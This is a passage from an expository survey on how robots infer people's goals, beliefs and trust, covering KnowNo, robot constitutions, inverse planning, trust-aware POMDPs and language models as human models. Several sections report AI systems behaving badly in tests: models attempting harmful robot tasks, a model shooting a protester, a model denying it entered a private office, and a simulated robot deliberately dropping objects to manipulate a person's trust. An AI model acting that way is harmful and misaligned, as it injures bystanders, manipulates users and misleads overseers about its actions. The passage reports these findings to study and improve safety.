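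### Asking the person when several actions remain plausible

Feedback comes after the robot has acted, but some mistakes are worth preventing. A cautious planner might act only when the language model strongly favours one action. It is hard to decide how strong that preference must be, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the model is right nine times out of ten. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that sets the threshold by checking the model's scores against scenes with known answers, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

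KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four different candidate actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds "an option not listed here" as E. The model then assigns a probability to each letter. Because every answer is a single letter, long descriptions no longer score lower just for being long.

Setting the threshold takes some preparation:

1. The researchers collect a few hundred calibration scenes, typically 400, of the kind the robot will meet. They generate the options for each one and label the right answer.
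2. For each scene, they compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high number means that the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the numbers from lowest to highest. With 400 scenes and an ε of 15%, they take the number in place 341, which is 401 × 0.85 rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

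If one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several do, it puts them to the person as a question.

Suppose *q* is 0.78, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.22. The woman is pulling at the drawer, and the model assigns 0.48 to telling her where the medicine is, 0.27 to fetching it, 0.17 to holding the drawer open, 0.05 to waiting and 0.03 to something not listed. Only the first two meet the threshold, so the robot asks which she would like. If calibration had gone better and the threshold were 0.30, only the first would remain, and the robot would tell her where the medicine is without asking.

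The surviving options are guaranteed to include the right answer at least 85% of the time, or 1 − ε in general, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 calibration scenes. Its number is then equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right answer passes the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the language model is bad, but a bad model produces a low threshold, so more options survive and the robot asks more often.

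Strictly, that 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 scenes the researchers could have collected. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly more cautious so that they can be 99% confident of reaching 85% with the set they did collect. Tasks with several steps need another change, because each action affects what the robot sees next and the steps are therefore not independent. The researchers treat a whole sequence as one example and use the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step.

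The guarantee depends on two conditions, and both are harder to meet with people than with blocks. One is that the new scenes are comparable to the calibration scenes, so a robot calibrated in the homes of adults who live alone has no guarantee in a nursery. Even in homes like those, the 85% is an average over all scenes. If the person has a false belief in 5% of scenes, the robot could miss the right action in all of them and still meet the guarantee.

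The other condition is that somebody can say what the right action was. In the basic method each scene has exactly one right answer, and an extension allows several acceptable ones. A labeller can quickly decide which bowl can go in the microwave, but it is less clear whether a robot should fetch a woman's medicine without being asked. If two sensible people label that scene differently, the guarantee covers only agreement with whoever did the labelling.

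Even when the right answer is among the options, the robot succeeds only if it can carry out the action, the description of the scene is accurate, and the person chooses correctly. Ren and colleagues assume that people choose correctly, and leave human error to later work. But a false belief can lead a person to choose wrongly. Suppose the remaining options are holding the drawer open and fetching a glass of water. The woman wrongly thinks her medicine is in the drawer, so she sincerely picks the drawer. The robot has asked her and done as she said, but she still doesn't have her medicine.

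In Ren and colleagues' tests of KnowNo, the robot planned correctly much more often when it could ask for help, but it asked in most scenes. On a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with Google's PaLM-2L as the planner and a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of scenes and asked for help in 67%. Without asking, the same planner was right in 62% of scenes. A simpler rule, which added up the model's probabilities until they reached a fixed total, needed help in 81% of scenes to match KnowNo's 87%. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of which actions they stood for, KnowNo still met the target but had to ask in 86% of scenes.

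Another test more directly addresses whether robots need to estimate what people want. An arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts, and the context revealed only some of these preferences. By asking about the rest, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. So asking can replace estimating someone's goal, at least when the person knows what they want. But the robot asked something in 92% of trials. The models date from 2023, so a newer one would presumably ask less, but even a well-calibrated robot can't respond to a wave by asking what it meant.

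### Checking an action against written rules

If someone clearly asks a robot to do something harmful that it is able to do, neither a success estimate nor a clarifying question will stop it. To guard against this, developers can write rules in ordinary language and have a language model check each proposed action against them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list of rules a robot constitution.

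The model checks whether an instruction breaks a rule in the constitution. This takes a single request containing the constitution, an image of the scene, a short description of the robot's role, and the instruction. In one example, a robot chef preparing a meal is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, flagged this as a fire hazard, cited the rule about hazards, and suggested turning the stove off first. People can read and change such a rule, unlike a probability inside the language model.

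The necessary rules are hard to anticipate, and staging dangerous scenes to discover them would be reckless. Sermanet and colleagues therefore generated both scenes and rules for their ASIMOV Benchmark. They started with ordinary images recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. A language model suggested a change that would make a scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The language model then wrote several possible situations for the new image, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules that would forbid the bad ones. The benchmark also includes questions based on hospital reports of injuries.

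The same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Gripping a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. One question in the benchmark describes a recycling robot with a curious child beside it and an instruction to ignore the child and crush the trash.

The main measure is how often the model's verdict on an instruction matches people's judgment of whether it is undesirable. Rules generated by the system gave the best result, 84.3%, beating both human-written rules and no rules. Automatic rewriting raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Even at its best, the model disagrees with people in about one case in six. The score doesn't separate dangerous approvals from needless refusals, which also matter to someone waiting for the robot's help.

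Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions are more robust when someone has tampered with the underlying model, while short ones depend more on the model being well aligned. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. For social robots, some rules would also require mental-state inference. For example, a developer could add the rule "If someone doesn't know that an object has moved, tell them." To apply it, the checking model would have to judge what the woman knows, even if the planner contained no estimate of her belief.

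RoboHarm, one of the 2026 tests that gave newer models the chance to do harm with robots, used real two-armed robots and five hazardous tasks. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reports that the tasks included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals, and that the models attempted harmful tasks without any special tricks. According to Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The two percentages must come from different counts, since 22 refusals leave 93% of trials rather than 97%, but refusals were rare on either count. Popular AI concludes that machines need hard limits of their own and shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

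*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested language models on a delivery task in which, unlike in RoboHarm, nobody asked for harm. The simulated robot had several tools, including a gun, and the model received an image from its camera at every step. On the way, the robot came across something unrelated to its task. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. When the robot came across a man attacking an employee, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

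People would probably disagree about shooting the attacker, but hardly anyone would defend shooting the protester. Multiplying each action's score by its chance of success would not have helped, because the gun worked. A rule check might have caught the action. Leaving the gun off the list of skills would have prevented it, and is the most reliable safeguard when the robot doesn't need the skill. The choice of model also mattered a lot. The same set-up produced 21 shootings with one model and none with three others, although thirty runs of a scene are too few to rule out shootings that happen a few per cent of the time.

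### The same situation in words and through a robot

A rule about children and knives works only if the model recognizes that a child is present and that the robot is holding a knife. A written question already includes both facts. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. Bhamidipaty and Robson did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two of their co-authors work there.

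One study tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios, presenting each scenario both as a written description and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

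Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed these experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates don't reflect what would happen in the real world. So 30 in 100 is not the chance that a household robot with this model will hand a child a knife. The study does show, as the researchers also conclude, that a model's good written answers about a situation can greatly overstate how safely it will act in that situation. They call for more work on testing and safeguarding models that control robots.

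This affects how much we can conclude from earlier results. Like the GenEM experiments, ASIMOV's image questions come with a written description of the situation, including the robot's role and, often, the people nearby. A robot has to pick out such facts itself from images that also show everything else in the room. Beliefs should be harder still to identify, because an image can show a toddler but not whether a woman saw her medicine being moved.

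Fable's denials are a different kind of failure, because a model that knows or suspects it went into the office has at least partly recognized what happened. Better vision alone wouldn't make its answer honest. The denials also weaken any check that relies on asking the model what it did. A record of the robot's movements, kept by software that the language model can't edit, would be a better way to find out whether the robot was in the office.

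## How explicit mental-state inference works

Inverse planning, the best-developed form of explicit mental-state inference, starts by working backwards from what a person has done, whereas the planners and checks described so far work forwards from the situation to a response. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, based it on a principle of rationality, which is the expectation that people do what they believe will get them what they want. An engineer can take a program that plans a sensible action for any given goal and belief and use it in reverse, by trying many goals and beliefs to see which would have produced the behaviour.

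### Inferring a belief from a walk to lunch

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched a simple animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck isn't in the scene, so nobody could identify it as his goal just by looking at what he was walking towards.

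The model that Baker and colleagues built, called Bayesian theory of mind, reaches the same conclusion in three steps:

1. It lists the combinations of desires and beliefs the student might have started with, and gives each a prior, which is its probability before he does anything.
2. For each combination, it works out what he would see on the way, how that would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to move as he did.
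3. It multiplies each prior by that likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior, the probabilities after watching him.

For a single action *h*, the calculation is

P(*b*₀, *b*₁, *d*, *o*, *s* | *h*) ∝ P(*h* | *b*₁, *d*) × P(*b*₁ | *o*, *b*₀) × P(*o* | *s*) × P(*b*₀, *d*, *s*)

where *s* is the situation, *o* is what the person can see of it, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are his beliefs before and after looking, and *d* is what he wants. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the rescaling comes last. A belief enters this formula twice. It follows from what the person could see, and it helps to cause what he does next, so the model can estimate it from either direction or from both.

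The first factor, P(*h* | *b*₁, *d*), is where the principle of rationality comes in. People don't always choose the best action, so the model assumes only that better actions are more likely:

P(*h* | *b*₁, *d*) = exp(β*U*(*h*)) / Σ*ₕ′* exp(β*U*(*h*′))

*U*(*h*) is how good the action looks to someone with that belief and desire, after subtracting the effort. When β is zero, people act at random, and the higher it is, the more often they pick the best action. The value that best fitted the first food-truck experiment was 2.5, which makes an action about twelve times as likely as one worth one unit less.

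Baker and colleagues compared the model's estimates with the average ratings of 16 people on 73 scenes. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were still did fairly well on desires (0.72) but failed on beliefs (−0.02).

A simple formula that used the character's movements and no mental states was a stronger competitor. It matched people's ratings of the character's beliefs about as well as the full model did (a correlation of 0.77), but it did much worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people watched someone search for three hidden food carts and had to infer where the carts were. The movement formula, refitted for this task, reached only 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model. A direct mapping can therefore do well on one kind of judgement and poorly on another. But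 this formula was only a weighted sum of a few cues, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large language model can learn. The correlations also measure agreement with people's guesses rather than accuracy, because the character was an animated triangle with no real beliefs.

### The moved medicine in numbers

The same calculation works for the woman at the kitchen drawer, here with invented numbers. Suppose she wants either her medicine or a spoon for making tea, and the robot's priors are 0.3 for medicine and 0.7 for tea. If she wants the medicine, there is a 0.9 chance she doesn't know it was moved to the cabinet and a 0.1 chance she does. She then opens the drawer.

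| What she wants and believes | Prior | Chance that she opens the drawer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0700 | 0.24 |
| Medicine, and thinks it is in the drawer | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.2160 | 0.75 |
| Medicine, and knows it is in the cabinet | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.2875, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Tea has one row because her beliefs about the medicine don't affect whether she goes for a spoon. Tea was the better guess before she moved, but now the probability that she wants the medicine and is looking in the wrong place is about three in four.

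In the other version of the story, she watched the medicine go into the cabinet. If the chance that she missed the move drops from 0.9 to 0.05 and everything else stays the same, the three posteriors become 0.73, 0.12 and 0.15, and tea is again the best explanation. The calculation gives different results for the two versions only because the robot recorded where she was during the move.

The robot still has to decide what to do. It gives each response a value for each possible state *m* of her mind, and chooses the response with the highest average, weighted by the posterior:

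*a*\* = argmax*ₐ* Σ*ₘ* P(*m* | *c*) × *U*(*a*, *m*)

Here *c* is the observed context and *U*(*a*, *m*) is how well response *a* turns out if her state is *m*. With invented values:

| Response | Wants tea | Wants medicine, looks in the wrong place | Wants medicine, knows where it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her where the medicine is | −1 | 10 | −1 | 7.3 |
| Ask what she is looking for | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
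| Fetch the medicine | −5 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Hold the drawer open | 4 | −3 | 4 | −1.3 |

Telling her scores highest, mainly because it does little harm if she only wants a spoon. With the same values but the posteriors from the other version, holding the drawer open scores highest at 3.1, and telling her drops to 0.4.

The row for asking assumes that she answers truthfully and that the robot then takes the best action, and it subtracts 2 for the delay and the interruption. With these values, asking is the best choice when the probability that she is looking for the medicine in the wrong place is between about 0.15 and 0.6. If she rarely took medicine, so that the prior for medicine was 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same tug on the drawer would bring that probability to only 0.44, and the robot should ask.

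The question should be about her goal rather than a choice between actions, because she knows what she wants but is wrong about where it is.

The main practical advantage of a readable estimate is that an engineer can trace a robot's mistake to the priors, the likelihoods or the values, and change the number responsible. What the robot tells its users about its reasoning may still be inaccurate. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction and found that none had checked whether the explanations people received matched the robot's internal reasoning.

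### Planning when the robot's actions change the person's mind

The drawer calculation covers a single response. Over a longer interaction, the robot's actions also change what the person thinks, and an action that achieves little now may teach the robot something useful. Engineers often describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it. "Partially observable" means that the robot can't see all of that state. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks actions that should earn the most reward over the whole task.

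Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a POMDP in which the hidden part was a person's trust in the robot. A robot arm and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Each time the arm reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The team earns these rewards:

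| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she thinks the robot has a chance *q* of moving the glass safely. Letting it try is worth 3*q* − 9(1 − *q*) to her, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.75. The threshold for the can is two thirds, and she loses nothing if the robot fails with a bottle.

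In the model, *q* is her estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed, and it rises with her trust θ, a number from 1 to 7. She lets the robot continue with probability *S*(*q* × reward for success + (1 − *q*) × reward for failure), where *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If she thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass, she lets it continue about 5% of the time. If she thinks it has a 90% chance, she lets it continue 86% of the time.

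The robot never sees θ, but it can estimate it from what she does. After each object, it updates its probabilities *b*(θ) to

*b*′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ p(θ′ | θ, *e*) × P(*h* | θ, *a*) × *b*(θ)

where *a* is the robot's action, *h* is whether she stepped in, and *e* is the outcome. The middle factor treats her behaviour as evidence of her trust, as the drawer was evidence of the woman's goal. The first factor is new, because it predicts how the outcome will change her trust. Chen and colleagues fitted both parts to data from 76 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object.

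The resulting plan starts with the bottles, which people let the robot handle even when they don't trust it much. Their trust grows as it succeeds, and the robot leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-based plan reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With a real robot arm and 20 people, nobody intervened for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. The teams also earned significantly more reward in both experiments.

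These results are good evidence that a robot should take people's trust into account, but weaker evidence that it has to estimate that trust. A fixed rule of doing the safest things first might have achieved much of the same benefit, and neither experiment tested one. The estimate is more valuable when the right action depends on how much the particular person trusts the robot. In an extended version of the paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If she let it continue, it inferred that she trusted it too much, and it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass.

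Nobody programmed this behaviour directly. By the researchers' chosen measure of reward, it did better on average than a plan that tried to maximize trust (−1.36 against −1.65). Many people would still object to a robot that drops things to manipulate them. The arm couldn't speak, but a robot that could would do better to warn her about the glass. Even when a robot estimates someone's mental state accurately, how well it uses the estimate depends on the available actions and on what the reward leaves out.

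### Comparisons with language-model planners

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tested inverse planning against a language model. Its system, CLIPS, helps a person who has given an incomplete or ambiguous instruction. In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each.

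CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them in mind, acts on her part of it, and mentions some of the robot's part. For each possible goal *g* and plan π, it combines what she did with what she said:

P(*g*, π | actions, words) ∝ P(*g*, π) × Π*ₜ* P(*hₜ* | *sₜ*, π) × P(*uₜ* | *sₜ*, π)

Here *hₜ* is her action at step *t*, *uₜ* is anything she says, and *sₜ* is the situation. A language model supplies only the last factor, by scoring how well her sentence fits a command the plan would call for. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. When a player asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the door that led to both gems she might want.

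The formula leaves out the robot's own actions. If they counted as evidence, a robot that had been standing still could conclude that the person's goal doesn't require its help.

The main test was a grid puzzle in which a player wants one of four gems behind locked doors and the robot can fetch keys or open doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems and also gave them to 100 people, who each judged 15. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions of it that used only the player's words or only her actions, programs that took the instruction literally, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V received the rules, the instruction and the last frame of the animation.

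| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its chosen help that was right | Share of the right help that it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal instruction, done efficiently | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V was barely better than chance. CLIPS also beat the other baselines on 25 simulated household problems, on which GPT-4V was not tested.

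The puzzle results are strong evidence for inverse planning in a small world with known rules, but they are out of date as a measure of language models. The puzzles also tested more than mental-state inference. CLIPS received an exact description of the grid and had a search program to find routes through it, while GPT-4V had to read a picture and plan several steps ahead without one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that this spatial reasoning may explain GPT-4V's poor results. Current models are far better at both reading images and planning ahead.

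A later comparison, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), simulated a person who states a preference such as "sweet" or "breakfast" and starts making one of 30 recipes, taking turns with the robot. Its system, BALI, uses a language model to propose and score possible goals, then searches a few steps ahead for actions that suit them. Over 967 runs, BALI made 4.9 mistakes per recipe without asking questions. With about two questions per recipe, this fell to 4.1 with a small language model and 3.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planners that prompted the same two models for the next action made 13.1 and 11.4 mistakes, respectively.

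Better guesses about the goal explain little of this gap. A third method, which estimated the goal from conversation and then chose one action at a time, named the right recipe about as often as BALI did without questions (56.7% against 57.5%), but still made 13.4 mistakes. BALI's advantage must have come largely from searching ahead, using the person's earlier actions, or serving several likely recipes at once. The next-action planners were also handicapped because their prompts contained the preferences and available actions but at most a brief account of what had happened. When Ghose and colleagues added the list of 30 recipes to the prompts, both planners' mistakes fell to 6.2, without any step that estimated which recipe the person was making. BALI made 1.9 mistakes with the same list.

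BALI also has a rule for when to ask. It measures its uncertainty about the goal by the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) log *p*(*g*), summed over the possible goals *g*. Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The robot asks if *H* exceeds the penalty for interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of goals. The penalty is highest just after the robot has asked a question. In the medicine example, the uncertainty between tea and medicine is 80% of its maximum, so the robot would ask unless the penalty was very high. The expected-value calculation favoured telling her straight away because it also took into account how little harm a wrong guess would do, which entropy doesn't measure.

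*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest comparison so far, though also the smallest. People worked with a robot arm to build a block structure, and each partner could see only a flat picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. Two of the conditions used the same language-model planner, conversation software and safety checks, and differed only in whether the robot also received an estimate of the person's picture. With the estimate, teams needed an average of 5.2 steps rather than 6.4, and people's trust ratings averaged 84.9 rather than 81.1.

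Unlike the other two comparisons, this design isolates the effect of the estimate. But only five people took part, all graduate students, and all finished the task in both conditions. The planner was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that the researchers chose for speed and cost, and the hidden information was a goal rather than a false belief. The results suggest that a stated estimate can save a weak planner about one step, but they don't establish that a stronger planner would benefit.

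### What the method costs

Inverse planning has to consider combinations of goals and beliefs, which multiply very quickly. If each of ten objects could be in any of five places, a person could hold nearly ten million different beliefs about where they all are. With a hundred possible goals, that makes almost a billion combinations, and in principle each needs its own plan. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, although good approximations exist for some problems.

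Researchers keep the calculation manageable by building much of it by hand. For CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed every goal, assigned a cost to each kind of action, and decided which actions people were likely to mention. Searching for plans in the household simulator took an unpredictable amount of time, so they derived a formula for that setting based on the number of remaining items and movements. Much of this work would have to be redone for a new kind of task. In some newer systems, a language model proposes the hypotheses, as in *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025). In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), it also supplies the likelihoods for an exact calculation.

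Explicit inference can still be slow when a language model does part of the work. On a real robot, BALI needed 12 to 14 seconds per step, even with a small model and a search only two steps deep. That delay is tolerable while someone is chopping vegetables, but much too long for returning a wave.

The assumption of rationality can also mislead the robot. Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 scenes from the analysis because the student's path made no sense for a rational person, but a household robot can't exclude strange behavior. Suppose the woman watched the medicine go into the cabinet but opens the drawer out of habit. The calculation assumed only a 0.05 chance that a woman who wanted her medicine and knew where it was would open the drawer. If the true figure for her is 0.4, the probability that she wants tea should be 0.36 instead of 0.73. A robot relying on the 0.73 estimate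 would hold the drawer open for her when she needs a reminder that her medicine is in the cabinet.

Finally, the posterior always adds up to one, even if the true goal isn't on the list. If she wants the scissors, which are also in the drawer, a robot that has considered only tea and medicine still assigns a 0.75 probability to her wanting her medicine, and tells her about the cabinet. If the list had included scissors, with a prior of 0.2 taken from tea and a 0.9 chance that she would open the drawer to get them, the probability for medicine would have been 0.48, and the robot would have asked. The comparisons by Zhi-Xuan and Mangalindan and their colleagues couldn't expose this error because the true goal was always among the candidates.

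An engineer can add an entry for "something else", but then has to decide how likely a person with an unknown goal would be to open a drawer. The engineer can also check the total before rescaling, which was 0.2875 in the original calculation. A very low total means that none of the listed goals explains the behaviour well, as when she climbs onto a chair by the window. This check does not catch the scissors case, because someone looking for medicine would be likely to open the drawer.

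## Language models as models of the person

Inverse planning needs a model that predicts what a person with a given goal and belief would do. Engineers have mostly built this human model by hand, but a language model can fill the role instead. It is prompted to predict what the person will do or how she will feel, and other software uses the prediction to plan the robot's action. In a next-action planner, by contrast, the language model is prompted for the robot's action directly.

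For each action *a* that the robot could take, the language model gives p(*h* | *c*, *a*), the probability that the person responds with *h*. The planner picks

*a*\* = argmax*ₐ* Σ*ₕ* p(*h* | *c*, *a*) × *U*(*a*, *h*)

where *U*(*a*, *h*) is how good the result is. In the kitchen, an engineer could have the model predict what the woman will do if the robot stays quiet. If she missed the move, a good prediction is that she will rummage in the drawer and then try the next one, which is reason enough to tell her about the cabinet. If she watched the move, a good prediction is that she will take a spoon. Neither prediction mentions a belief.

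A prediction like this is easier to check than a proposed action, because the robot can see what she does a few seconds later, whereas people may never agree on whether "tell her" was the right proposal. The engineer can also decide how bad it is to interrupt someone, instead of leaving that to what was typical in the training text. This approach takes more computation, because the model has to make a separate prediction for every action the robot considers. If the robot plans several steps ahead, the model also has to make one for every way the earlier steps might turn out.

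### Predicting judgements and trust in 2023

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, ran the first study of this approach for robots. They had language models predict people's actions, their judgements of a robot's manners, and their trust in it. The two models, now several generations old, were text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model about a sixteenth of its size. "Zero-shot" means they received no examples or extra training for the task. Every question was multiple-choice, as in KnowNo, or asked for a rating.

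On each of three datasets, Zhang and Soh compared both models with an existing one that researchers had built or trained specifically for that dataset:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Error, GPT-3.5 | Error, FLAN-T5 | Error, purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | How appropriate people find a robot's action, from 1 to 5 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | How much a person trusts a robot after watching it work | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
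| SocialIQA | The answer to a question about people's motives, feelings or next actions | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

Each dataset has its own measure of error, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Without task-specific training, GPT-3.5 did about as well as the specialized models on the two robot datasets. It did better on SocialIQA, where it was compared with BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model. Zhang and Soh could not inspect the training data of either model. They thought the data was unlikely to include SocialIQA, but both robot datasets were publicly available in raw form.

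MANNERS-DB has 800 test scenes from a simulated household, and 15 people rated each one. When the ratings are reduced to acceptable or unacceptable, GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority on 73.3% of scenes, and the average human rater agreed with the majority on 73.6%. But where people were divided about an action, GPT-3.5 tended to put too much of its probability on one rating. A planner that multiplies those probabilities by rewards would underestimate the risk of annoying someone.

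FLAN-T5's poor result on Trust-Transfer was largely due to the prompt's format. In each of the 189 cases, the model is given a person's trust in the robot on three tasks and a description of two demonstrations, and must predict the person's trust afterwards. FLAN-T5 mostly repeated the earlier ratings. Zhang and Soh suspected that this was because the prompt presented those ratings as questions with answers, in the same format as the final question, which made them look like examples to copy. Rewriting them as ordinary sentences cut FLAN-T5's error from 0.211 to 0.165. GPT-3.5's result hardly changed. A robot's estimate of how much someone trusts it could therefore depend on how an engineer formats the person's history.

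### The 56 personal-space cases

GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes about manners on particular actions. It agreed with the majority on 96% of scenes in which the robot carried small objects, but on only 56% of vacuuming scenes and 52% of mopping scenes, the two most intrusive actions in the dataset. It accepted every mopping scene that people accepted, but also so many others that people agreed with fewer than half of its approvals.

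Zhang and Soh examined 89 failures on these two actions. In 56 of them, the robot would clearly invade someone's personal space, for instance because a person was standing on the patch of floor it was about to clean. They asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anybody's personal space, and both answered wrongly all 56 times. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before answering, it got 15 right. In one case it still got wrong, it noted that the closest person was 0.53 metres away and that the working area measured 2 metres, but concluded that the robot would not intrude on that person.

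The score of zero out of 56 overstates the failure, because every scene had already produced a mistake and the right answer was always "yes". A model that habitually answered "no" would get the same score. The reasoning about the 0.53 metres is more informative. GPT-3.5 had the relevant numbers and identified the question as one about personal space, but it failed to work out that the person was inside the area to be cleaned. A better estimate of how people feel about being vacuumed around would not have fixed this error.

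The models also worked from a written list of distances, while the human raters saw a picture. Current models can process images and steer a robot across a room, so this mistake is probably much rarer now. But misreading the surroundings is still a problem, and it was one of the main reasons Claude models behaved worse in the 2026 robot simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues than in written versions of the same scenarios.

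### Clearing a table with and without trust

To test whether such predictions are good enough for planning, Zhang and Soh reused the table-clearing task that Chen and colleagues had used for their trust planner. A robot removes three bottles, a can and a wine glass, and a person can step in at any point. In this simulated version the robot never fails, but the person doesn't know that. Every intervention therefore lowers the score, and a run without any earns 8 points.

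In the simplest version of the planner, the prompt gives the rules and the history so far, and asks whether the person will step in if the robot reaches for, say, the glass. A standard planning algorithm then looks for the choices with the highest expected reward. Zhang and Soh also tried two ways of bringing in trust:

- The question can ask whether the person will trust the robot to remove the glass. The planner assumes that she steps in if the answer is no.
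- After each turn, the language model can predict whether her trust went up, went down or stayed the same, and the software adds that to the history as a sentence.

These are the average points over 10,000 simulated runs:

| What the prompt asks | Trust changes in the history | GPT-3.5 | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she will do | No | 6.14 | 5.95 |
| What she will do | Yes | 6.15 | 5.94 |
| Whether she will trust the robot | No | 6.13 | 6.01 |
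| Whether she will trust the robot | Yes | 6.17 | 6.10 |

The trust planner by Chen and colleagues scored 6.17 in the same simulation. The uncertainty on each average is about 0.034.

In this small test of whether a robot needs an explicit estimate of a person's mental state, the result depended on the model. With GPT-3.5, including trust added at most 0.03 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Predicting the person's action alone already worked about as well as a planner designed around trust. With FLAN-T5, including trust added 0.15 points and closed about two thirds of the gap to the trust planner.

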